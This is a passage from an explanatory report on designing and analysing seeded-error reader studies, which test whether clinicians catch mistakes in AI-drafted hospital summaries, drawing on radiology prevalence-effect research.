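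Reliance is behavior, such as signing a sentence without opening the record. It isn't a fault in itself, since most sentences are right. Reliance is well placed when the reader accepts correct statements and rejects wrong ones. Describing it takes separate rates for correct and wrong statements, because a single percentage can hide missed errors. If a 17-sentence summary contains one error, a reader who signs it unread has handled 16 of the 17 statements correctly, or 94%, but has missed the only error.

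An experiment with laypeople shows how far ratings and reliance can diverge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people received eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Confidence in own final answer when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | Accepted correct answers | Rejected wrong answers |
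|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.92 | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 5.47 | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 5.43 | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 5.61 | 80% | 23% |

When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to reject the AI's answer. Adding sources raised confidence nearly as much but made people more likely to reject the wrong answer. Judged by confidence alone, the two additions would have looked about equally good. The rejection rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between rows matter more than the rates themselves.

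Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When participants did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question and rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't. More diligent participants may have been more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a study has to log when participants open sources. Some participants found an answer more credible simply because it had links.

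In the pharmacist experiment, participants rated their trust in the AI's advice from 0 to 100 after every assisted check, and those who saw the probabilities trusted it more. Yet they made the correct decision 93.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% for those who saw only the yes-or-no matches. They were less likely to follow good advice to accept a bottle (94.1% against 99.2%), but also less likely to follow bad advice. Which group relied on the AI more appropriately depends on how much worse it is to dispense the wrong drug than to recheck the right one.

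The result that matters most for safety in that experiment is also the least certain, because each pharmacist saw only two wrongly filled bottles that the AI had approved. With 15 pharmacists per group, those who saw the probabilities rejected such bottles in 25 of 30 decisions (83.3%), and the others in 23 of 30 (76.7%). Lester and colleagues present the higher rejection rate as a safeguard against bad advice.

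### Perceived workload and when to ask

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Physical demand will hardly vary for readers at a desk, but dropping it makes the total score harder to compare with other studies.

A lower score is ambiguous in the same way as a shorter review. Readers may find the work easier because the flags led them to the right sentences or because they stopped checking the unflagged ones. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can compare the reader's performance rating with the number of errors the reader left in. If highlighting makes readers feel more successful while d_u falls, it is falsely reassuring them.

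Workload questions fit best right after each block of summaries, while readers still remember how it felt, and they are neutral enough not to reveal the study's purpose. Trust questions are riskier because a reader who has just rated a statement about being suspicious of the system may read the next block more warily. The full trust scale should therefore come after the last summary is signed. By then, however, half the readers will have spent an hour or more without highlighting, so a single trust rating right after the highlighted block is a reasonable compromise.

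Rating trust after every item, as the pharmacists did, shows how trust changes after a false alarm, but it also repeatedly reminds readers that the AI might be wrong. Asking readers to think aloud as they work is even more intrusive. When Liu and colleagues tried it in pilot tests, participants either fell silent or found the task more demanding. All questions about trust and workload should come before the debriefing, because a reader who has just seen a list of missed errors will give different answers.

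## Sample size and analysis

A study with three states, several ways of scoring a catch, and separate measures of time and trust can produce dozens of comparisons, and a few will look impressive by chance. Before the first reader starts, the team should write down which measures it will base the result on and how it will calculate them.

### Four estimates to fix in advance

When highlighted summaries are compared with the same summaries without highlighting, the changes that matter most are in detection of flagged errors, detection of unflagged errors, net detection at the detector's real recall, and false corrections (correct statements that readers make wrong). The example below assumes detection rates of 90% for flagged errors (d_f), 35% for unflagged errors (d_u) and 50% without highlighting (d_0). Flag recall (r) is 85.7%, as for CARE on hospital-course summaries.

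| Estimate | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors | d_f − d_0 | +40 points |
| Unflagged errors | d_u − d_0 | −15 points |
| Net change | r × (d_f − d_0) + (1 − r) × (d_u − d_0) | +32 points |
| False corrections of flagged statements | Share changed with the flag − share changed without it | 10% − 1% = +9 points |

The net change, calculated from the earlier formula for the share of errors caught, hardly depends on how many unflagged errors readers catch. If they caught none, it would still be +27 points. Researchers who reported only the net change could therefore approve a display that had stopped people reading the unmarked text.

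False corrections add up even when they look small in percentage points, because a CARE-like summary has about 1.4 false flags for its one error. In the example, highlighting leads readers to catch about 0.33 more errors per summary but also to create about 0.13 new ones, offsetting more than a third of the gain. The team should also count false corrections in unflagged text, where highlighting may well reduce them.

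### A worked sample size

The change for unflagged errors should determine the size of the study, because it is the main safety question and the hardest of the four to measure. Suppose the team wants to detect a fall from 50% to 35%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real, and tests at the 5% level, so that it would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. If every reading were independent, the number needed in each arm would be roughly

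n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 166

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. A slightly fuller version of the formula gives about 170.

Readings by one person aren't independent, though. Someone who misses one error is more likely than average to miss the next, so the team learns less from six readings by one reader than from one reading by each of six readers. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one reader's results are. With m unflagged errors per reader, the team multiplies the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. If m is 6 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.5, and each arm needs about 255 readings, or 43 readers.

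| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Readings per arm | Readers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 170 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 213 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 255 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 425 | 71 |

A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. When the average detection rate is 50%, it implies that individual readers' rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The three clinicians who tested CARE had a standard deviation of 27 points for omissions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Three people are too few for a reliable estimate, but a team without pilot data should at least work out what it would do if it needed 71 readers per arm.

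Giving each reader more errors reduces the number of readers needed, but less than proportionally. With 12 unflagged errors per reader and a within-reader correlation of 0.1, the design effect rises to 2.1 and the arm still needs 30 readers.

In the rotation described earlier, differences between readers largely cancel out, and the design effect falls to about 1 − ρ, or 0.9. With six errors per state, the team needs about 26 readers in total instead of 86. But each must review 18 summaries, which takes nearly three and a half hours at the pace of the CARE reviews. The reduction in readers is also smaller if highlighting makes some readers careless and others more careful. The smaller rotation, with 30 readers reviewing 12 summaries each, yields 120 readings per state, enough to detect a fall of about 17 points but not 10.

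### Oversampling and reweighting

All of these figures count only unflagged errors. If 15% of the seeded errors were unflagged, as with a fairly good detector, the highlighted arm would need over 1,100 error readings to include 170 of unflagged errors, even before any allowance for the design effect. With six unflagged errors per reader, each person would have to read 40 errors. (The arm without highlighting needs no such increase, because every error in it is unmarked.)

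The team therefore has to leave more errors unflagged than the real detector would, and then correct for this in the analysis. For example, if half the errors are unflagged, and readers catch 90% of flagged errors and 35% of unflagged ones, they catch 62.5% of the errors in highlighted summaries. That figure applies to a detector with 50% recall. CARE's actual recall is 85.7%, so the corrected figure is 0.857 × 90% + 0.143 × 35%, or 82%.

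Recall also varies with the documents. Bedi and colleagues report 83% for radiology reports and 95% for long discharge records, and the net change in the example ranges from 31 to 37 points between those values. A team should show the result for several values of recall, so that a hospital can use its own value. If recall differs by type of error, the analysis should weight each type separately.

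Reweighting corrects the mix of errors, but it can't undo any extra wariness that readers develop after seeing half of the errors go unflagged.

### Readers and errors in one model

A study's results can depend on which errors are seeded, just as they can depend on which readers take part. In the Oregon pilot, recognition ranged from 16% to 68% depending on the safety issue, so a different set of issues could have produced a very different average. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that an analysis can address whether another set of stimuli would give similar results only if it treats the stimuli as a sample. The sample needn't be random. It is enough that the researchers could have chosen other stimuli, which is clearly true of seeded errors.

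A mixed-effects logistic model handles both sources of variation at once. For reader j and error k, let p_jk be the probability that the reader catches the error:

logit(p_jk) = β0 + β1 × F_jk + β2 × U_jk + a_j + b_k

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). F is 1 if the error is flagged, and U is 1 if the summary has highlighting but the error is not flagged. Each is 0 otherwise, so both are 0 for summaries without highlighting. The term a_j describes how much better or worse than average the reader is, and b_k describes how easy the error is to detect. The model assumes that a_j and b_k follow normal distributions with mean zero, and it estimates the spread of each.

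For an average reader and an average error, the rates in the example give β0 = 0, β1 = 2.20 and β2 = −0.62. The effect of β2 in percentage points depends on the detection rate without highlighting. A stronger reader who catches 65% of errors without highlighting would catch 50% of unflagged errors with it, a loss of 15 points. If 18% of readers catch an error without highlighting, 11% would catch it when highlighting leaves it unflagged, a loss of 7 points. The team should therefore convert the coefficients into average detection rates over all its readers and errors.

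The detection rate for a typical reader and error is not the same as the average rate across all readers and errors. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where people judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, the statistical model's rates for a typical person and text were slightly higher than the raw proportions. The gap could be larger in a study whose errors vary greatly in difficulty.

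The model above also assumes that highlighting shifts every reader's logit by the same amount. Adding random slopes, which allow a separate highlighting effect for each reader and each error, removes that assumption. *In dialogue with an avatar, language behavior is identical to dialogue*, an experiment on how people phrase sentences, included as many random slopes as the data would support. Six readings per reader in each state may not support many, so the plan should list which terms the team will drop first if the software can't fit the full model.

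Variation between errors also limits how much power extra readers can add. Suppose highlighting lowers detection of unflagged errors by 15 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across errors. However many readers took part, power could not exceed about 50% with six different errors, or about 88% with 12. The six unflagged errors that each reader sees should therefore come from a larger pool.

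Some experiments find almost no variation of this kind. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) fitted a similar model to people's judgments of whether a poem was by a human or an AI, and found that the differences between people and between poems were effectively zero. Most of those judgments were close to guesses. Readers who check a summary against a record aren't guessing, so it would be rash to plan a reader study on the assumption of the same result.

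The simple design effect accounts for readers but not errors, so simulation is a better way to set the final sample size. The team fits the model to pilot data, uses it to generate many artificial studies of a given size, and counts how often the analysis detects the effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did this with a pilot of 57 people and artificial samples of 100 to 500. Power passed 80% at 300, so the researchers recruited 320 people and kept 304. A seeded-error pilot will usually be much smaller, so the simulation should also include larger differences between readers than the pilot showed.

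If each reader sees only one state, adjusting for a baseline score can account for some of the differences between readers. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) gave 66 participants two puzzles before the main task and included each person's average score in the model. Two unhighlighted summaries could provide the baseline, but with one error in each, a reader could only score 0, 1 or 2.

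### How radiologists analyze reader studies

Multireader multicase methods solve the same problem for medical images. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe free software based on the Obuchowski–Rockette model, which starts from one score per reader in each condition:

θ_cj = μ + τ_c + R_j + (τR)_cj + ε_cj

Here θ_cj is the score of reader j in condition c, and μ is the overall average. The condition effect τ_c corresponds to β1 or β2 in the logistic model, and R_j corresponds to a_j. The term (τR)_cj allows the condition to affect readers differently, as a random slope does. Because all the readers have seen the same cases, the model allows the error terms ε_cj to be correlated, rather than including a separate term for each case.

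The score is often the area under a curve that summarizes readers' confidence ratings, but the software also accepts sensitivity, the share of diseased cases a reader detects, which is equivalent to a detection rate. The software compares only two conditions and a seeded-error study has three states, so the logistic model is probably easier to use for summaries, especially when each reader sees only some of the errors in each state.

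The radiology literature offers guidance on trading readers against cases. Hillis and Schartz plan a study using the results of five radiologists who read two kinds of heart scan for 114 patients. To detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve with 80% power, the study would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. A team with fewer can treat its readers as fixed, but its conclusions then apply only to those people. They also ask authors to state which population their conclusions cover, because many papers don't.

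### Ability and willingness to call an error

A reader can catch more errors by telling right from wrong better, or simply by objecting to more statements. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate H, the share of errors that the reader calls wrong, and the false alarm rate F, the share of correct statements that the reader calls wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas, which for a yes-or-no judgment are

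d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the reader distinguishes errors from correct statements better. The criterion c measures reluctance to call something an error, with 0 as neutral.

| Text | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Unflagged | 40% | 2% | 1.80 | 1.15 |

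These readers' hit rate is twice as high on flagged text, mainly because they are more willing to call an error there. Their d′ differs only a little. If they were equally willing to call errors in unflagged text, and their d′ there stayed at 1.80, they would catch about 75% of its errors. They would also challenge about 13% of its correct statements, or roughly two per summary, instead of 2%.

Some extra reluctance is sensible because only about 1% of unflagged sentences are wrong in CARE's hospital-course pattern. At that error rate, a criterion of 1.15 is right for someone who considers a missed error about 12 times as bad as a false correction. Many clinicians would put the ratio higher for a wrong dose.

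The criterion depends on how much readers check as well as on their attitude, because a reader who never checks a statement can't object to it. Suppose readers had the same skill on unflagged text as on flagged text but skipped half of the unflagged text. Their hit rate would drop to 40% and their false-alarm rate to 5%, giving a d′ of 1.39 and a criterion of 0.95. This could be mistaken for lower ability and greater reluctance to object, even though the readers had only checked less. Logs of which source passages they opened can help distinguish skipped checks from a change in ability or attitude.

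*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* shows what the two measures can add. Its participants, who had no medical training, searched mammograms for cancers with the help of red boxes. Correctly placed boxes raised d′ and made people more willing to report a cancer. In the second experiment, half of the 40 participants received a strong warning to ignore the boxes and half received encouragement to use them. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned participants had a higher d′ than the others but about the same criterion, which means they were better at telling cancers from normal tissue and not just more or less willing to report one. A milder warning in the first experiment had no detectable effect.

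These measures are not finite when a reader has no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count, but when each reader sees few errors, the result depends heavily on the amount added. For someone who catches 3 of 6 errors and challenges none of 60 correct statements, adding 0.5 gives a d′ of 2.40 and adding 0.25 gives 2.64. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models, which analyze all the readers together instead of calculating each reader's measures separately from a few responses.

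### Showing that unflagged errors are no worse off

To support a vendor's claim that highlighting doesn't reduce vigilance, the team needs a non-inferiority test. It decides in advance on the largest loss it would accept, called the margin, and claims success only if the whole confidence interval for d_u − d_0 lies above minus the margin. A non-significant difference between d_u and d_0 isn't enough, because a small study will usually find no significant difference even if there is a real one.

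With a margin of 10 points, a true rate of 50% in both arms, 80% power and a 95% interval, each arm needs about 390 independent readings. The design effect of 1.5 raises this to about 590 readings, or 98 readers, per arm. In the rotation, about 59 readers in total would be enough. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number of readings and readers needed.

Clinicians should set the margin after seeing the harm ratings and before seeing any results, because the acceptable margin depends on how harmful the missed errors are. At CARE's recall, a 10-point fall in d_u means 1 or 2 more missed errors out of every 100. A large gain on flagged errors may make that tolerable, but less so if the extra misses are wrong doses.

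CARE's trial could not have passed such a test, because the range calculated earlier for d_u on omissions includes losses of up to about 15 points.

### Review times and multiple outcomes

Review times are usually skewed because a few reviews take far longer than the rest. Five reviews of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 30 minutes have a mean of 12 minutes, which is longer than four of the five. Researchers often analyze the logarithm of the time instead, as *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* did for response times, with a random effect for each person. The estimated effect is then a ratio, such as "10% shorter with highlighting". The model can also include a random effect for each summary. *Photographs of manipulable objects are named more quickly than the same objects* gives the ability to include both as one reason to prefer mixed models to older methods, which average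 over one or the other.

A hospital pays for total minutes, including the 30-minute review, so the report should also give the ordinary mean. The team can calculate a confidence interval for the mean with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, but it should resample whole readers. Resampling single reviews, as Bedi and colleagues did for their intervals, leaves out the uncertainty about which readers happened to take part.

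Time spent in the source record needs two analyses, because a reader who never opens the record has a time of zero, and zero has no logarithm. The team can first compare how often readers opened the record, and then how long they spent in it when they did.

If a study tests four independent outcomes at the 5% level and highlighting affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. The team doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if it will call the display a success only when detection of flagged errors improves and detection of unflagged errors passes the non-inferiority test, because one false positive alone isn't enough. If either result alone would count as success, each test needs a stricter threshold, such as 2.5%. The team can treat trust, workload and comparisons by specialty as secondary outcomes, reporting them in full but not using them to declare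 success.

### Reporting guidelines

No established checklist fits these studies exactly. The closest is probably DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed with 151 experts from 18 countries and published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It covers small studies in live care, where the supported decisions affect patients. A seeded-error study is a simulation, so it falls outside this scope, but many of the 27 items still apply. Under these items, researchers report the exact version of the AI system, how they recruited users and decided how many to include, what training the users received, and when and why users departed from the system's advice.

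DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional because early clinical studies often have other aims. Leaving that group out of a seeded-error study would remove d_0. DECIDE-AI also has no item on trust, because the experts knew of no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. Vasey and colleagues also warn that following the guideline doesn't show that a study's methods are sound.

CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, is a useful supplement. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, it covers how people interact with the AI, the skills users need and the analysis of error cases. A seeded-error study should also publish every planted error with its correct version, its harm rating and the share of readers who caught it in each state.

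### A checklist for published results

The CARE trial was too small to show whether highlighting makes clinicians neglect unmarked text. The clinicians edited unflagged unsupported sentences slightly more often than flagged ones, but at the average error rates in CARE's data, the 37 reviews with flags contained only about 40 unsupported sentences, and the 38 without flags contained about as many. Even if all the readings were independent, the nine-point difference between the overall editing rates with and without flags would have a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. Bedi and colleagues call the trial preliminary. The table applies the other questions to it.

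| Question to ask | Clinician study of CARE |
|---|---|
| Did readers also review summaries without highlighting? | Yes, in 38 of 75 reviews |
| Did researchers assign flags to errors at random? | No, the software chose them |
| Did a catch require the reader to do something? | Not in the main result, which also counted omissions that the software displayed |
| Did the team name one main outcome? | Yes, coverage of omissions |
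| How many readers and errors does the claim about unflagged text rest on? | Three readers and some of about 40 unsupported sentences |
| Do the conclusions extend to other readers? | No, the tests compare reviews within each of the three clinicians |
| Did the flags match the current product's recall and precision? | Unclear, because they came from an earlier version |
| Did anyone check the edited summaries for new mistakes? | No clinician scored them |
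| Does the paper report time alongside detection? | Yes |
| Were the readers independent of the authors? | No, all three were co-authors |

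## Why laboratory vigilance may not carry over to practice

A well-run reader study can still mislead a hospital, because clinicians who check 12 summaries for researchers may not check their own patients' summaries as carefully. In *From authoring to editing*, which proposes a way to teach trainees to review AI-written notes, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue that human review protects patients only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review. A laboratory session mostly measures competence, because readers are given a summary and a record and have no other work to do.

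Evaluations of AI scribes in live use don't show whether clinicians review the notes either. In the largest one that Raka and colleagues cite, residents who adopted a scribe spent 94 fewer minutes in the record software per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 fewer for all adopters. It is unclear how much of that saving came from typing less and how much from checking less.

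### Rare errors

The prevalence effect is the best-studied reason to expect more misses in practice. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it in an artificial baggage-screening task, in which volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. They missed a far larger share of the tools when few displays contained one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, miss rates rose from about 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else.

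A leading explanation is that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, and stop searching sooner. A clinician who seldom finds a serious error might notice that "severe aortic stenosis" looks odd but let it pass, or might never open the cardiology note. Attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts.

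The rarity of each kind of error may matter as much as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A tool that makes some kind of error in one in four summaries may confuse left and right in only one in a thousand. A study that plants one left-right error among 12 summaries could therefore make clinicians look much better at catching this error than they are in practice.

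### Known cancers in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, compared how radiologists read mammograms in a working clinic and in a laboratory session with a much higher share of cancer cases. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

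| | Routine work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Readers | 14, each reading a few of the cases | 6, each reading all 100 |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in routine work. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible to someone looking for them. The mammograms had marks from computer-aided detection software, which evidently did not prevent the misses.

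The laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study, expected to find cancers and had time set aside, so rarity may not be the only cause. Evans and colleagues considered changing only the prevalence, but judged such an experiment impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their routine cases showed cancer. Testing a realistic rate in the laboratory would take each reader 150 hours, assuming 50 cancers at a prevalence of 1% and the pace of the three-hour session.

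Judging by the published rates, something besides reluctance to report a cancer may have been involved. The d′ calculated from those rates, which measures how well readers tell cancers from normal cases, was 1.79 in the laboratory and 1.37 in the clinic. If readers had kept the laboratory d′ and only become more reluctant, with the clinic's false alarm rate of 20% of normal cases, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers instead of 30%. Hurried reading or wandering attention could account for the rest. But there were only 50 normal cases, and the data are consistent with a true false alarm rate in the clinic as low as about 11%. At that rate, reluctance alone would explain nearly the whole gap.

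The odds of catching a cancer in the clinic were about 0.32 times the odds in the laboratory. If detection dropped similarly among clinicians who review summaries, a laboratory study would overstate safety, though not necessarily the benefit of highlighting. The table applies the 0.32 ratio to the detection rates from the earlier sample-size example, with CARE's flag recall of 85.7%.

| | Laboratory | Practice, with the same drop in odds |
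|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors caught | 90% | 74% |
| Unflagged errors caught | 35% | 15% |
| All errors caught with highlighting | 82% | 66% |
| All errors caught without highlighting | 50% | 24% |

Highlighting would add more than 40 percentage points in practice, compared with 32 in the laboratory. But clinicians would miss 34% of errors in a hospital that expected them to miss 18%.

The drop may well differ between flagged and unflagged errors, because highlighting divides the text into parts with different error rates. In CARE's hospital-course pattern, 39% of flagged sentences and 1% of unflagged sentences are wrong, compared with 6% overall. The prevalence effect should therefore make readers object more readily to flagged text and less readily to the rest, even if they don't particularly trust the software.

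### Reluctance, ability and feedback

In a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, prevalence did not affect the area under the curve, which measures how well radiologists rank abnormal cases above normal ones. A reader can rank cases equally well and still report fewer of them as abnormal, so this result does not necessarily contradict those from the Boston clinic. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalyzed a study with 14 readers to see whether prevalence had changed their confidence ratings. According to Evans and colleagues' summary, the ratings did change, in a way that fits a shift in the readers' threshold.

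The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports this reading. Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, people were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects tended to come from small studies and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

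Feedback may make the laboratory effect larger than the effect in practice. The shift was greater when experimenters gave people feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, people mostly hear that there was nothing to find. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying leukemia cells, the shift appeared only when people received feedback. Clinicians seldom learn which errors they have left in a summary, so rarity might affect them less than people in these experiments. Still, radiologists in routine screening don't get immediate feedback on each case either, and those in the Boston clinic missed 30% of the planted cancers.

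### Being watched and expecting errors

A clinician who knows that researchers will compare each signed summary with an answer key has a reason to open the record more often than usual. Where clinicians read seems to matter less. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of test mammograms at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference in overall performance. But both groups knew they were taking a test, so the comparison can't show how radiologists perform when nobody is checking.

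Readers' awareness of being studied may also fade over months in practice, but a three-hour laboratory session is too short for that. All 14 radiologists in the Boston clinic had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognizing an inserted case during the nine months.

Expecting errors is a separate influence on readers, because researchers can change what people expect without changing the material. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists searched the same 47 chest X-rays for signs of cancer, with clinical histories that made disease seem more or less likely. Those who expected more disease reported more disease that wasn't there. In another experiment, reported in Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the number of abnormal X-rays that radiologists expected did not affect how accurately they found lung nodules.

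If the first result applies to summaries, readers who suspect planted errors will change more correct statements than clinicians do at work. A laboratory study could then overestimate how often clinicians make false corrections, as well as how often they detect errors. The neutral instructions described earlier may reduce this problem.

### Protected time and habit

CARE's clinicians took 11.4 minutes per review. At that pace, a doctor with ten summaries to sign would need almost two hours. Few hospital doctors have that much time, and the easiest step to skip is opening the source record. Skipping it could hurt detection of unflagged errors most, because a clinician with three minutes per summary might still check two or three flags but would have little time for anything else.

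More time doesn't necessarily help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forced slower responses among several remedies that failed to improve detection in an earlier set of experiments. But participants in those experiments were searching a single picture, while someone checking a summary could use the extra minutes to look up the echocardiogram report.

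Readers in a short study also haven't had time to get used to the tool. A clinician whose drafts are nearly always right learns that checking the record seldom reveals an error, and gradually stops checking. The mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion* imitated this process by starting with ten correct suggestions. Even the most experienced readers then rated far fewer images correctly when a suggestion was wrong. But every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to this result. It also can't show how readers would perform after a thousand correct suggestions.

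Twelve summaries are about one day's work for a clinician who signs ten a day. In a month, that clinician would sign about 200 summaries and, if errors followed CARE's hospital-course pattern, encounter about 30 wrong sentences that were not flagged. If they noticed only a few of these, they could come to believe that unmarked text was almost free of errors.

Long pilots give physicians time to become less watchful, but may not measure whether they do. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that 11 attending physicians used Stanford's MedAgentBrief in live care for ten weeks. The published error rates depend on what those physicians noticed, so the tool would have appeared to improve if they had become less watchful.

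### Where practice may be better

In at least one direct comparison, radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread in the laboratory mammograms they had first read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, their decisions about which women to recall were significantly better in the clinic, and the radiologists also differed less from one another there.

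This conflicts with the Boston results, and it isn't clear which comparison is more accurate. The Boston researchers planted cancers they had already confirmed. When a study draws on past clinical readings, it can include a cancer the clinic missed only if somebody found it later, which may make the clinic's readings look more accurate than they were. On the other hand, radiologists may care less about a recall decision in the laboratory because it affects nobody.

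Clinicians who sign summaries may know the patient, an advantage that screening radiologists usually lack. A doctor who has discussed a patient's weak heart muscle with the family will probably notice that "normal pumping function" is wrong without opening a report, whereas a reader in a study has to look it up. The advantage is smaller when the doctor took over the patient that morning, as often happens in hospitals.

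Legal and professional responsibility may also make clinicians more careful at work. Evans and colleagues expected motivation to be higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' films. The miss rate was still higher there, so responsibility doesn't guarantee detection.

An error in a signed summary may still be caught before it harms the patient. A pharmacist may query the dose, or the patient may tell the family doctor that there was never a plan to see a rheumatologist. Reader studies leave out these later checks, so they overstate the harm from each missed error. But other clinicians may copy the error into their own notes before anyone questions it, which makes it look better supported.

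*For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by older speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. But errors were common in those notes, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. A language model's errors usually fit the sentence, so the same amount of care may catch fewer of them.

### From images to text

Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, treat overlooked typos and unseen cyclists at an intersection as examples of the same failure, in which people look at something clearly visible and don't notice it. They argue that such failures are an inevitable result of mental processes that usually serve people well. A clinician who overlooks "right" in a summary where the record has "left" may be failing in the same way.

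Unlike the target in a picture search, which is in view the whole time, most planted errors in summaries aren't visible in the sentence itself. A reader can recognize "severe aortic stenosis" as an error only by comparing it with the cardiology note, and has to decide whether to open that note at all. When errors are rare, readers may miss them mainly because they stop opening the record. Once they have the note open, a contradiction between "moderate" and "severe" takes little judgment to recognize.

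Rarity leaves d′ nearly unchanged in picture searches, but skipping the comparison in summaries would lower it, as in the earlier example of readers who skipped half of the unflagged text. A lower d′ in the low-error condition of a summary study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong, even though it differs from the imaging results.

Matching faces is a closer parallel, because people compare two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. In the experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. When people sort ambiguous items without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, and they begin to count borderline items as part of the rare category. A clinician who meets few real errors might likewise start correcting harmless differences in wording.

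The imaging results are a good reason to expect some loss of vigilance in practice. They don't show how large the loss would be for text, so a hospital shouldn't use the 18-point difference from mammography as a correction factor.

### Edited drafts at NYU Langone

The study of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, was a simulation carried out before any pilot, according to its primary paper, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Ten residents edited summaries of past hospital stays under the time limits described earlier, and nobody used the edited versions to care for a patient. The study is still often mentioned as evidence of lapses in practice, and Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes the tool as "piloted" on those admissions.

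For each stay, the residents edited the summary that physicians had written at the time and one drafted by AI, without being told which was which. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Attending physicians then compared the edited versions. In 52 of 200 comparisons, they judged that the physicians' version had less invented or wrong content. In 19 they judged that the AI version had less, and in 129 they saw no difference. In 43 of the 52, they rated the physicians' version only slightly better.

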